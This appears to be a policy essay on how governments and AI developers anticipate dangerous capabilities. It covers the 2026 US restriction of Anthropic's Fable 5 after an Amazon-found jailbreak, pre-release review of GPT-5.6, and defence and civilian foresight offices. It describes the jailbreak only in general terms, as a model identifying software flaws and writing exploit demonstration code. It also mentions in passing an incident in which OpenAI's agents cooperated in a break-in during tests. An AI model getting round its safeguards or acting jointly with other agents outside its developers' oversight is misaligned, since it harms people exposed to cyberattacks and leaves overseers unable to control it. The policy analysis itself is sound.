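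One argument for this is that the NSA employs experienced hackers and knows what foreign attackers are trying to do, whereas the centre leads unclassified tests. But the NSA is also much more secretive, and its expertise does not cover every dangerous ability. A review that selects models by their cyber skills could miss one that is ordinary at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens.

The order also states that it is not intended to create a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. The government used a different law to restrict a model ten days after Trump signed the order and seven weeks before the framework was due.

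### A phone call about Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

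Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials arranged for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this account to two sources familiar with Amazon. Bessent had been leading the response to Anthropic's Mythos model because of the danger cyberattacks pose to banks.

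At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then called a meeting of top White House officials, according to The Decoder. The government spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but Anthropic considered the problem minor and refused. Shortly after 5 p.m., Lutnick sent a letter that required government approval before any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

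| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Finding the weakness | Researchers at Amazon |
| Warning the government | Jassy, and at least five other companies |
| Calling officials together | Cairncross, the national cyber director |
| Signing the order | Lutnick, the commerce secretary |
| Testing the safeguards | CAISI, at some point before the government lifted the order |

None of the press accounts credits CAISI with the warning. The NSA, however, was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 more organisations than the government had approved, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Officials therefore already distrusted Anthropic when they learned of the Amazon finding, which may help explain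 why they acted so fast.

Chance also played a large part in the escalation. If Jassy's call had been scheduled for the following week, officials might have heard from the other companies first, or Anthropic might have fixed the problem before anyone in government knew about it. Jassy could also reach a cabinet secretary within hours, while a security researcher with the same evidence and no such contacts would probably have waited much longer.

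### Whether the evidence justified the order

The two sides disagreed about what Amazon had found. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Trump's adviser David Sacks described a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon usable. The government complained that Anthropic had been asked to fix the fault or withdraw the model and had done neither.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In response, Anthropic tested eight other models, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders ordinarily ask.

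Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its comparison is the right one because a jailbreak matters most when it gives people something they could not already get. If a small, widely available model can produce the same code, withdrawing Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker. To defend the order on its facts, the government would need evidence that the technique gave access to more than the examples in the Amazon report show.

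On June 26, the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls entirely on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

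CAISI's known contribution comes at this stage. According to Anthropic, its researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a hole, so this does not prove the order was a mistake, but it does suggest that officials should have asked the centre earlier. Its staff already had an agreement with Anthropic and experience testing safeguards, and could probably have tried the Amazon prompts on several models within a day or two.

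The best argument against waiting is that officials did not know how bad the problem was. If the technique had exposed everything Mythos 5 could do, even two more days might have let an attacker do lasting damage, and the government could lift the order later. That argument supports acting quickly on a credible warning, but it is a weaker reason for keeping Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks, which was long enough to test the warning properly.

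### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group at first, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

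OpenAI had been discussing the release of GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the Anthropic order and had let officials preview what the model could do, so nobody had to raise an alarm in this case. On June 24, Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The same source said that officials intervened because the model had abilities like those of Mythos.

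OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies on June 26. The government had approved their participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which suggests that it chose the companies itself and didn't need approval. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

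The Hugging Face break-in began three days later, and one of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version. The officials could hardly have foreseen this, since OpenAI's own leaders had not yet understood what was happening in their tests. But the break-in shows a limit of reviewing a model just before release. The review mainly covered what customers might do with GPT-5.6, while the most serious incident of that month came from what the model did inside OpenAI.

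Conner calls this licensing in a longer article, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that a company that has watched a rival lose its best models will treat a request as an order. The timing supports this argument, because OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks after the Anthropic order and Altman publicly called it "bad news". Still, OpenAI had been working with officials before that, so it might have agreed anyway. We would learn more if a developer refused a request, but the threat of export controls makes that unlikely.

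### Knowing without power, and acting without proof

The British institute publishes measurements that others can examine and dispute, but it cannot make anyone act on them. The Commerce Department shut down two models in a day without publishing its legal basis or technical evidence. Rozenshtein thought the likely legal basis, the export regulations, was plausible, but noted that nobody had used them before to control access to an AI model.

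This secrecy makes it harder for other developers to prepare. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. But if the benchmark is classified, a company with a model near that level can't tell whether it reaches it. Tech Policy Press proposes that officials keep the detailed tests secret and publish a simpler measure, based on computing power or ability, so that developers know whether the government will review their models. This seems a reasonable compromise, although developers might then design models to stay just below the threshold.

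The order also covered users in allied countries and made no known exception for government testers, so on its terms the British institute needed Washington's approval to use either model. The institute published work on OpenAI's Astra in September and on Mythos 5 in October, which suggests that any interruption was short. But its ability to warn British ministers now depends on the American government as well as on the developers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that developers have been deciding who gets access case by case, with no common standard.

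Parliament could give the British institute the power to block a release in Britain, but developers would then probably share less with it. They currently show it unreleased models knowing that the worst outcome is an unwelcome report. If a bad result could close the British market to them, Parliament would also have to give the institute a legal right of access to replace the lost goodwill.

The American problem is easier to fix, because one department already runs the tests and has the power to restrict models. Whenever the commerce secretary restricted a model because of what it could do, CAISI could publish a short finding within, say, ten days. The finding would not have to describe the jailbreak. It could use terms from a scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which rates how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack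 it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it.

A scale written by developers may well be too lenient, so the centre should be free to change it. A director who can lose the job at short notice might also hesitate to contradict a secretary who has just acted. But a published finding would give the developer something specific to fix or dispute, and give the secretary a reason to consult the testers before signing the next letter. Lutnick could introduce this without a new law, since the centre already reports to him.

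## Defence offices created to prevent technological surprise

The US Department of Defense has employed people to prevent technological surprise since 1958, so it has had far longer than any AI developer to learn which arrangements last. It has tried an agency that builds new technology and a small group of analysts who wrote for the defence secretary. Two expert committees later proposed another kind of office, which would track a threat from its first faint signs until there was a plan for dealing with it.

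These offices mostly watched foreign rivals. But in them, as in an AI developer, the person who sees a danger usually needs somebody else's money or authority to act on it.

### DARPA and its prototypes

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The Defense Science Board attributes the surprise partly to an American belief that such a launch was still years away. Four months later, the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, to prevent similar surprises.

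DARPA pays companies and universities to build early versions of technology that may not work. If a prototype works, the Pentagon learns what is possible, ideally before its rivals do, and can start on both the weapon and the defence against it. If several attempts fail, rivals will probably find the problem hard too. In the mid-1970s, after Soviet-made missiles had shot down many modern aircraft in the Middle East, DARPA started work on a small test aircraft that radar could hardly detect. Its first flight in 1977 showed that such an aircraft could fly, and the Air Force went on to buy a stealth attack aircraft, the F-117.

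OpenAI's 2023 plan to test models specially trained for misuse used a similar method. In both cases, staff try to make something dangerous to find out whether it is possible, and then have to guard what they make.

DARPA's first director answered to the defence secretary, but the director now answers one level down, to the under secretary for research and engineering. DARPA can manage with less access to the secretary because it has its own budget of roughly $4 billion a year. A programme manager with an odd idea has to convince DARPA's leaders, but not the general whose aircraft the idea might make obsolete.

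Programme managers typically stay for three to five years. Someone who expects to return to a university or a company has less reason to keep a failing project alive and less to fear from annoying a senior officer. The turnover also brings in people who know the latest research. However, they take that knowledge with them when they leave, and a threat that takes fifteen years to develop will outlast at least two managers.

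DARPA can build a prototype to show that something is possible, but it cannot make the armed forces use it, and there may be no one willing to pay for it. The Defense Science Board admired DARPA's culture but thought it was the wrong organisation for rushing equipment to troops, because that work needs experts in training and delivery more than technology developers.

### The Office of Net Assessment

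The Office of Net Assessment had much less money than DARPA but much better access. It began in 1973, after an agreement between Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). Its job was to give the defence secretary independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, including each side's advantages and any problems that were coming. Andrew Marshall, its first director, ran it for about four decades.

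A net assessment compares American weapons, forces and policies with those of other countries, often in 100 pages or more, and tries to forecast how the balance will change. Unlike an intelligence assessment, it includes highly secret details, according to The Washington Times (2016). An analyst who knows only the other side's forces cannot work out whether the United States can already cope with the threat they pose.

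The office's director reported directly to the secretary and had about $20 million a year, or half a percent of DARPA's current budget. Because the office did not build weapons and could not order anyone else to, its influence depended on whether the secretary read its work and agreed with it.

Marshall argued that the United States should choose weapons partly for what they would make the Soviet Union spend. The Soviet Union had a very long border and its leaders strongly feared air attack, so a force of American bombers would push them to spend heavily on air defences, which could not threaten the United States. In 1986, Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, made this approach an official theme of defence planning under the name "competitive strategies". Its effect on weapons purchases is less clear. The Reagan administration had already revived the B-1 bomber in 1981,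 so Marshall's argument may have given Weinberger a better reason for something he wanted anyway.

By 2016, critics in the military and Congress were complaining that the office produced too few net assessments. They told The Washington Times that it spent most of its budget on outside research, some of it of questionable value. If they were right, the office's direct access to the secretary was of little use, because it was producing little of what it existed to provide. But the assessments were top secret, so outsiders could not easily judge the complaint, and the office could not publish its best work to answer it.

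The Defense Science Board described the office as highly respected, but thought its scope was too narrow and its role too informal to guide high-level decisions about surprise.

### The order to close it

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment on March 13, 2025. His memo reassigned all its employees and cancelled related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley welcomed a saving of more than $20 million a year, according to Fox News (2025). Other Republicans had accused the office of working on projects unrelated to its mission. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, warned that the Pentagon would now concentrate on short-term priorities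 and understand Chinese strategy less well.

*Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025), published on the day of the order, reported that Hegseth intended to rebuild the office. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the new version would be "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities". *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* story, also reports that a spokesman suggested the office would reopen with a new focus. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since rebuilt the office, or whether a new director would report to the secretary as the old one did. A rebuilt office might well produce more of the assessments that critics wanted, but analysts whose work has to match a secretary's priorities are less likely to tell the secretary that those priorities are wrong.

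The office had lasted more than fifty years under many secretaries of both parties, so a unit that depends on one patron can last a long time, but one person's decision can end it. Because the office wrote mainly for the secretary, few others in the Pentagon would have noticed if its reports had stopped. If a secretary closed DARPA, by contrast, companies and universities would lose contracts, military officers would lose projects they were waiting for, and many of them would complain to Congress.

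Ash Carter tried to protect a different office, the Strategic Capabilities Office, from his successors. He created it in 2012, when he was deputy defence secretary, and it finds unexpected new uses for weapons the military already has, according to the Department of Defense. Inside Defense reported that Carter, by then secretary, signed a 12-page directive on November 14, 2016, the week after Donald Trump won the presidential election, giving the office a formal place in the Pentagon. A directive makes it harder for an office to disappear through neglect, because a successor has to act to get rid of it. The Office of Net Assessment also had a directive, but that did not stop a secretary who wanted it closed.

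### Neglected threats and true unknowns

The Pentagon's head of acquisition commissioned the Defense Science Board's study in May 2008. The Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2008) raised the concern that opponents could surprise the United States cheaply and without leading-edge science.

The Defense Science Board classed cyberattacks, attacks on satellites and nuclear weapons as "known" surprises, as distinct from threats lost among other possibilities. Better forecasting would not have helped much with these, because officials already had the warnings. They had put off acting because the problems were difficult and expensive, success was hard to measure, and commanders did not want to expose their own weaknesses. Another reason, the Board thought, was that the country had not yet "been hurt badly enough". It wanted the secretary of defense to set measurable goals with dates,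 and to hold exercises in which the attacks succeeded, so that forces would learn to keep working despite them.

The National Research Council's *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013), a study for the Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard, sorts surprises mainly by how fast they arrive. "Intelligence-inferred" surprises develop over years, and the armed forces know about them but may not have prepared for them. Surprises from disruptive technology or new tactics take hours to months. They include new uses of familiar technology, such as roadside bombs, and "black swan" events that monitoring could not have predicted. The council put extreme natural disasters in this last group, along with "self-inflicted" surprises from blind spots in the military's own systems.

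Sorting threats by speed helps identify who has to respond. A planning staff can deal with a threat that takes five years to arrive, but whoever is on duty has to deal with one that takes five hours. The council recognised that the same ability can require both planners and on-duty staff. AI developers had been tracking models' hacking skills for years before July 2026, yet OpenAI's on-call staff had only days to work out that its agents were cooperating.

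The council was probably too pessimistic about self-inflicted surprises, at least for AI. An organisation may find a flaw in its own product by testing it, though not by watching rivals. For surprises that happen anyway, the council recommended backup systems, spare power and space on ships for new equipment, and training in which things go wrong.

### From scanning to a response

Both studies set out a sequence of steps. The Board's five steps end when senior leaders receive a package they can act on, while the council's six continue until forces have the new equipment or tactics and have practised with them.

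| Work to be done | Defense Science Board | National Research Council |
|---|---|---|
| Find early signs | Scanning and sifting | Scanning and awareness |
| Work out what an opponent could do with them | Capability projection | Assessing surprise |
| Compare this with existing defences | Net assessment | Also part of assessing surprise |
| Choose a response | Options analysis, then a decision package | Prioritisation, options and decision |
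| Find the money and someone to do the work | Not a separate step | Resource and transition planning |
| Deliver the response | A separate fielding office | Implementation and fielding |
| Practise using it | Separate exercises | Force response |

The quantity of material makes scanning difficult. The Defense Science Board cited an estimate that more than 600,000 scientific articles appeared in 2003. An analyst who read 20 a day for 240 days a year would get through 4,800, so reading them all would take at least 125 full-time analysts. The Board therefore recommended software that tracks the most innovative researchers, their collaborators and their funding, and picks out changes for people to examine.

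Staff would then drop a topic for the time being, follow its commercial progress, research it further or give it a "deeper dive". Dropped topics would come up again in later rounds. For a deeper dive, staff would use simulations, experiments or prototypes to find out what an opponent could build, and then test it against American defences, which would already be enough for some threats.

The Board wanted an unbiased team to compare possible responses to the remaining threats. It found that the Pentagon usually left this comparison to the champion of one idea, who arranged the alternatives so that idea won. A product team that assesses the risks of its own launch has the same temptation.

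Both committees praised the Navy's security programme for submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which had been running for more than 35 years by the time of the Board's report. Its staff look for any way that someone could find the submarines, including methods that no enemy is known to have. This is closer to an AI developer's problem than most military examples, because the staff are looking for weaknesses in their own side's system. The programme has a protected budget and answers to the Navy's top leaders, and its staff are allowed to see secrets that the Navy normally keeps in separate compartments. Its results are mostly secret, though, so outsiders have to rely on the two committees' judgement that it works.

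### The office the Board wanted

The Defense Science Board normally avoided recommending new organisations, but it made an exception and proposed a Capability Assessment, Warning and Response Office (CAWRO). The office would run the whole sequence and make recommendations directly to the defence secretary. One deputy director would come from the intelligence agencies and another from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A small permanent staff would work with people on loan from industry, universities and government, much as at DARPA.

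CAWRO would also have money for prototypes, and the Board wanted to protect the office's budget. The Board expected much of the Pentagon to "see it as their duty to marginalize" the office, since every warning would imply that someone had failed to prepare. The office would have to offer practical remedies with its warnings to make them easier to accept.

The Board also proposed two smaller bodies. A red team of five or six people, reporting to the deputy secretary, would challenge national strategy. A Rapid Capability Fielding Office, under the acquisition chief, would have a permanent core of 20 to 25 people and set up a temporary team for each urgent project. The Board estimated that the Pentagon's existing rapid programmes spent about $50 billion from 2005 to 2009. Most of this went on defences against roadside bombs, which were already killing soldiers when the spending began.

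There is no sign that the Pentagon ever created CAWRO. Hicks (2010), a reply to the study from a senior Pentagon policy official, welcomed its general aims, pointed to the new Cyber Command and noted that faster fielding was already under way, but did not mention the office. This is weak evidence, because the reply concerned the study's second volume of supporting papers. There is better evidence from 2013, when the National Research Council considered whether the Navy could leave the job to a "surprise office" under the defence secretary, by which it meant Carter's Strategic Capabilities Office. That would be an odd choice if CAWRO had existed.

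The Board's advisers also kept doing some of the scanning themselves, with a "quick look" at strategic surprise in 2014 and another in 2018. In the second, the Defense Science Board (2019) listed ten areas in which the country might regret inaction by 2028, including defence against autonomous systems and the security of the electrical grid. A list every four years is useful to a new secretary, but an opponent can field a new capability between lists.

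Parts of the Board's plan exist. *Direct Report Offices*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), describes a red team that serves the secretary and deputy secretary by anticipating how adversaries will think and act. In 2017, the American Institute of Physics reported plans for a cell that would track enemy capabilities and technology around the world. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering includes a group that forecasts technology and compares countries' technical strengths. But the Board's main complaint was that only the secretary was responsible for all the steps, and adding specialists in separate offices does not fix that.

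### Eight places to put a naval office

The National Research Council wanted the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer, to set up a "surprise mitigation office" with the heads of the Marine Corps and Coast Guard. The office would lead the first four steps, then pass the work to existing organisations that buy equipment and train forces. The council rejected simply telling everyone to think about surprise. The Navy had once announced a plan for networked warfare, FORCEnet, without enough resources or anyone in charge, and it had been ineffective.

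The council considered eight places for the office. It thought the Office of Naval Research was good at spotting new science but too far from the people who run operations. The Navy's information and intelligence staff already had a major job, and many of the weaknesses would be in ships and weapons they did not manage. The Strategic Capabilities Office could help with threats to all the armed forces but would not concentrate on naval ones.

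The Navy had recently closed an office on its headquarters staff, the Naval Warfare Integration Office (N00X), so creating another was not an obvious answer. N00X had given useful advice about what the Navy lacked, but the council reported that the office had too little money, staff and authority to be effective.

So the council favoured N9I, an existing headquarters office that coordinates warfare programmes and manages their budgets. This would give the new staff a route to the Chief of Naval Operations through an office with influence over spending. But people who have to balance this year's budget may keep putting off preparations for a threat that may arrive in ten years. The council left the final choice to the Chief of Naval Operations, who may have known of plans that the council didn't know about.

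Inside Defense reported at the time that tight budgets could prevent the Navy from setting up any new organisation. As with CAWRO, there is no sign that the Navy set one up. The council had tried to avoid this by choosing an existing office, N9I, but that office would still have needed more staff.

### Money, access and the power to test

The offices differed less in how well they could imagine threats than in what they could do afterwards.

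| Office | Reporting line | Money | Power to build or test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Under secretary for research and engineering | About $4 billion a year | Pays for prototypes | Operating since 1958 |
| Office of Net Assessment | Defence secretary | About $20 million a year | Analysis and outside studies | Ordered closed in 2025, with a promise to rebuild |
| N00X | Navy headquarters | Too little to be effective | Advice on capabilities | Closed before 2013 |
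| CAWRO | Defence secretary | Protected budget | Experiments and prototypes | No sign of creation |
| Naval surprise office | Chief of Naval Operations, probably through N9I | Access to a budget office | Modelling and threat studies | No sign of creation |

DARPA, the office that has lasted longest, has the most money and no direct line to the Secretary of Defense. Five cases are too few to prove that money matters more than access, and DARPA also survived because the armed forces and industry wanted what it produced. But its budget let it pursue unpopular ideas without first persuading the people whose plans those ideas threatened. The Office of Net Assessment could only argue for its ideas, so it needed a secretary who would listen.

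For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to DARPA's budget is computing power that the anticipation team controls. A team with its own allocation could investigate a strange result on the day it appeared, or train a small model to test whether a suspected ability was real. Otherwise, it would have to ask a research manager to delay other work for a danger it could not yet demonstrate. A promise of computing power, such as the one OpenAI made to its Superalignment team, does not give a team that control.

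## Civilian foresight units and the warnings they gave

Governments also employ civilians to look for problems that ministries of health, law or finance may face in five or twenty years. These foresight units collect early signs of change, write scenarios describing several ways the future could turn out, and question the assumptions behind current policy. Unlike DARPA, few can build a prototype to support a warning, so they depend on a ministry to take it seriously and pay for a response. Singapore put its unit in the prime minister's office, Finland gave the task to a parliamentary committee, and the United States gave it to analysts in an intelligence office. Britain left a board of officials to deal with the lessons of a pandemic exercise.

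### Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures

Singapore's foresight work began as an experiment in the Ministry of Defence in the late 1980s. According to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Who We Are*, the government set up a scenario office in the Prime Minister's Office in 1995. In 2009 it added the centre to look into possible blind spots and do open-ended long-term research. Since 2015 the centre has belonged to the Strategy Group, the part of the Prime Minister's Office that coordinates planning across ministries.

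The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight for Governance in Singapore* (2019) describes how the centre's staff, nine people at the time, worked. They read journals, news and internal memos and talked to contacts abroad, looking for "emerging strategic issues", which are at an early stage but could overturn the assumptions behind a policy. They asked officials from several agencies how ready Singapore was for each issue, revised their account of it and passed it to the agencies concerned. If those agencies were already dealing with the issue, the staff dropped it.

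Since 2004, a separate Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme has searched for early clues under the officials who coordinate national security. Peter Ho, the civil servant who founded the centre, said in Brunswick Group's *What are the odds* that agencies had expected to be "surprised time and again".

The centre lists three issues that led to discussion or action. One, China's ambitions in research, led to a longer study. Another, genetic tests sold directly to consumers, prompted the health ministry to explore a stronger, compulsory moratorium on insurers' use of genetic information. After a warning about the third, fake video and audio, the law ministry made sure that legislation on misinformation would account for the new editing technology.

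These results are unusually specific for a foresight unit, but the centre chose the examples itself, and none required a minister to give up a favoured plan. The law ministry seems to have had legislation in mind already, so officials could easily use the warning when it arrived.

The centre also listed three issues it had deferred. One was growing loneliness, and related online scams, despite or because of technology such as social media and chatbots. This issue probably looks more important now than it did in 2019. A foresight unit that judged itself only by the warnings ministries took up would be tempted to stop looking for such issues.

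The centre's staff can raise issues with decision-makers in several ways. The permanent secretaries, who run the ministries, sit on the centre's advisory board, and their deputies meet in a separate network. The centre also links its work to reviews of whole sectors and to ministries' strategic budget meetings. In 2010 the finance ministry set up its own foresight unit to build this work into budgeting, according to the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a review of eight countries. The same review found no finance ministry that used its powers to make a government look further ahead when deciding where to invest, so the effect of the budget link is unclear.

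Charlene Han directs both futures work and strategic planning in the Strategy Group, so a warning has a short route to the national agenda. But Ho considers it one of the centre's main roles to "challenge conformist thinking", according to the Civil Service College's *New Capabilities in Strategic Leadership*, and staff may find it awkward to challenge a plan their own director coordinates. OpenAI created a similar difficulty when it put its safety teams under a research executive.

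Singapore has also put a lot of effort into preparing the officials who receive the warnings. Every three to five years, officials from many agencies write a set of national scenarios. A team of 80 researched one set, and the centre presented the results to more than 8,000 officials. About 2,000 of them played a game based on the results. The School of International Futures reports that foresight skills also count towards promotion. An official who has helped to write a scenario is probably more likely to recognise it when it starts to happen.

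Outsiders mostly admire the arrangement. OECD OPSI's *The Centre for Strategic Futures in Singapore* presents it as a clear example of how to put anticipation at the core of government. The School of International Futures gave Singapore five out of five for the level of activity, impact and innovation, but it describes these marks as subjective and gave them while choosing which countries to study. It also cites Singapore's quick recovery from the global financial crisis, which is weak evidence because Singapore's economy differs from others in many other ways.

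Ho's career may explain much of the centre's success. Ho held senior posts across the government for 34 years, became head of the civil service and promoted foresight throughout. The School of International Futures warns that a system built by one champion can be fragile. The British AI Security Institute's closeness to the prime minister has similarly depended on one adviser. Singapore's centre has lasted sixteen years since Ho retired from the civil service in 2010, so it probably no longer depends on one champion, although Ho is still its senior adviser.

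### Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland's parliament created its Committee for the Future in 1993, during deep economic trouble. The committee has 17 members of parliament, and its counterpart in the government is the prime minister. At least once a term, the government must give parliament a report on the country's long-term prospects and the government's own goals. The committee's main task is to prepare parliament's response, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*.

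An adviser with access to a leader can warn them immediately and in private, but only while the leader is willing to listen. In Finland, a prime minister with no interest in the distant future still has to produce the report, and members of parliament can point out what it omits. This process is too slow for a danger that will arrive in a week, but it doesn't depend on anyone's friendship with the prime minister. The Committee for the Future's *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021) describes a nearly 30-year tradition of producing a report in each electoral period.

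Finland's prime minister chooses the report's theme, according to EPTA, a network of bodies that advise European parliaments on technology. The prime minister can therefore avoid a subject such as pandemics. Finland partly makes up for this by having each ministry review the emerging problems in its own field the year before an election. An AI developer that copied the Finnish arrangement would have a similar problem if its chief executive could choose which abilities the forecast covered.

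The committee also has little power to make the government act on a report. Unlike Finland's specialised committees, it does not usually handle legislation, as the Committee for the Future's *Agenda 2030 Reports and Future Reports in the parliamentary term 2015–2018* (2018) explains. It can start a debate about a neglected danger, but others have to change the law or provide the funding.

Even a duty to report can lapse if nobody checks that it is done. In 1974, the US House of Representatives required nearly all its standing committees to make forecasts about the matters they oversee. Some people told the School of International Futures that nobody held the committees to account, and that very few committees now make these forecasts. In Finland, one committee exists largely to respond to the government's report, so its members would notice if the report did not come. Since 2020, New Zealand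 has made the chief executive of each government department responsible for a public briefing on long-term risks and opportunities every three years.

### Global Trends and the pandemics it described

Every four years from 1997, analysts at the US National Intelligence Council wrote *Global Trends*, a public report on about the next twenty years. The council belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates American intelligence agencies. The council's Strategic Futures Group produced the more recent editions. The council timed each edition for the start of a presidential term, and other governments used the report in their foresight work.

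The 2008 edition, published eleven years before Covid-19, described a possible pandemic of a new, highly transmissible respiratory illness before 2025. The analysts expected such a disease to start where many people live close to animals, for example in parts of China or Southeast Asia. They considered bird flu a likely cause but also mentioned the SARS coronavirus. The 2017 edition included a scenario in which a pandemic sharply reduced travel and trade in 2023, a few years later than Covid-19 did.

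It is hard to trace any decision to either warning. The School of International Futures found that many foresight exercises around the world had identified pandemics, but that governments had failed to act on them or had lost interest. *Global Trends* was also poorly suited to prompting action. It listed a pandemic among dozens of other dangers and didn't estimate what preparation would cost, and no official was responsible for replying to it. The analysts reasonably aimed to give a new administration context, but somebody else would have had to use their scenario to work out how many masks to buy and how much to budget.

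Other people had also warned the government about pandemics, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. A pandemic was what the Defense Science Board called a "known" surprise, and after eleven years of warnings, another year of them would probably not have helped much.

On August 20, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would cut her office by more than 40%. She abolished the Strategic Futures Group. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) quotes a letter in which she accused the group and a council of outside advisers of "injecting partisan priorities into intelligence projects". According to NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She's Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office's Staff*, her team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* and concluded that it violated professional standards.

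Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* recounts that former officials suggested another motive to *The New York Times*. They said the report's statements about climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without reading the draft. But even if the draft was biased, Gabbard could have sent it back for correction or published it with her objections. Abolishing the group also removed the people who would have written the next edition.

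Hegseth had ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed five months earlier. Unlike that office, the Strategic Futures Group published its main work and had readers all over the world, but this did not prevent its closure. The School of International Futures describes *Global Trends* as appearing between a presidential election and the inauguration. If the group had published the 2025 edition in that period, Gabbard could still have closed the group, but she could not have kept its last warnings from the public.

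### What happened to the lessons of Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, British officials rehearsed their response to a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. They concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient to cope with one. Of the exercise's 22 lessons, 14 were still incomplete in June 2020, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024). By then, Covid-19 had already killed tens of thousands of people in Britain.

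| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | Officials hold the exercise |
| February 2017 | A ministerial subcommittee on threats and hazards discusses pandemic influenza, and never meets again |
| March 2017 | The government sets up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to improve preparations |
| August 2017 | The official in charge of emergency planning warns that the programme lacks resources |
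| April 2018 | Two ministers report progress and promise another update in early 2019, a year after the original deadline for finishing |
| November 2018 to November 2019 | The board does not meet |
| January 23, 2020 | The board meets again |
| June 2020 | 14 of the 22 lessons remain incomplete |

Officials from the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health jointly chaired the readiness board. On paper, it reported through the health secretary and the minister for the Cabinet Office to the subcommittee on threats and hazards, but the subcommittee had held its last meeting a month before the board began. Nobody above the two ministers regularly asked what the board had finished, and each department could expect the other to press for progress.

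The board's existence may even have done some harm. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that he was reassured to hear of a structure with resources to do the work. He would have learned much more from a list of unfinished lessons. Similarly, a director who hears that their AI company has a safety committee should ask when it last met.

The board missed its original deadline of early 2018 months before the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal reached its peak, and the Inquiry concluded that it would have finished late even without that planning. The delay is usually attributed to the planning, known as Operation Yellowhammer, which took staff away from pandemic work. Ministers could reasonably put Yellowhammer first, because it dealt with a real emergency that had a fixed date. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister,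 told the Inquiry that it also helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy when Covid-19 arrived.

Scotland did better with the same exercise, although its preparedness board had also stopped meeting for more than six months. Eight of the 22 recommendations were incomplete there when the pandemic struck. The two governments may have counted completion differently, so we can't conclude much from this comparison about which arrangement worked better.

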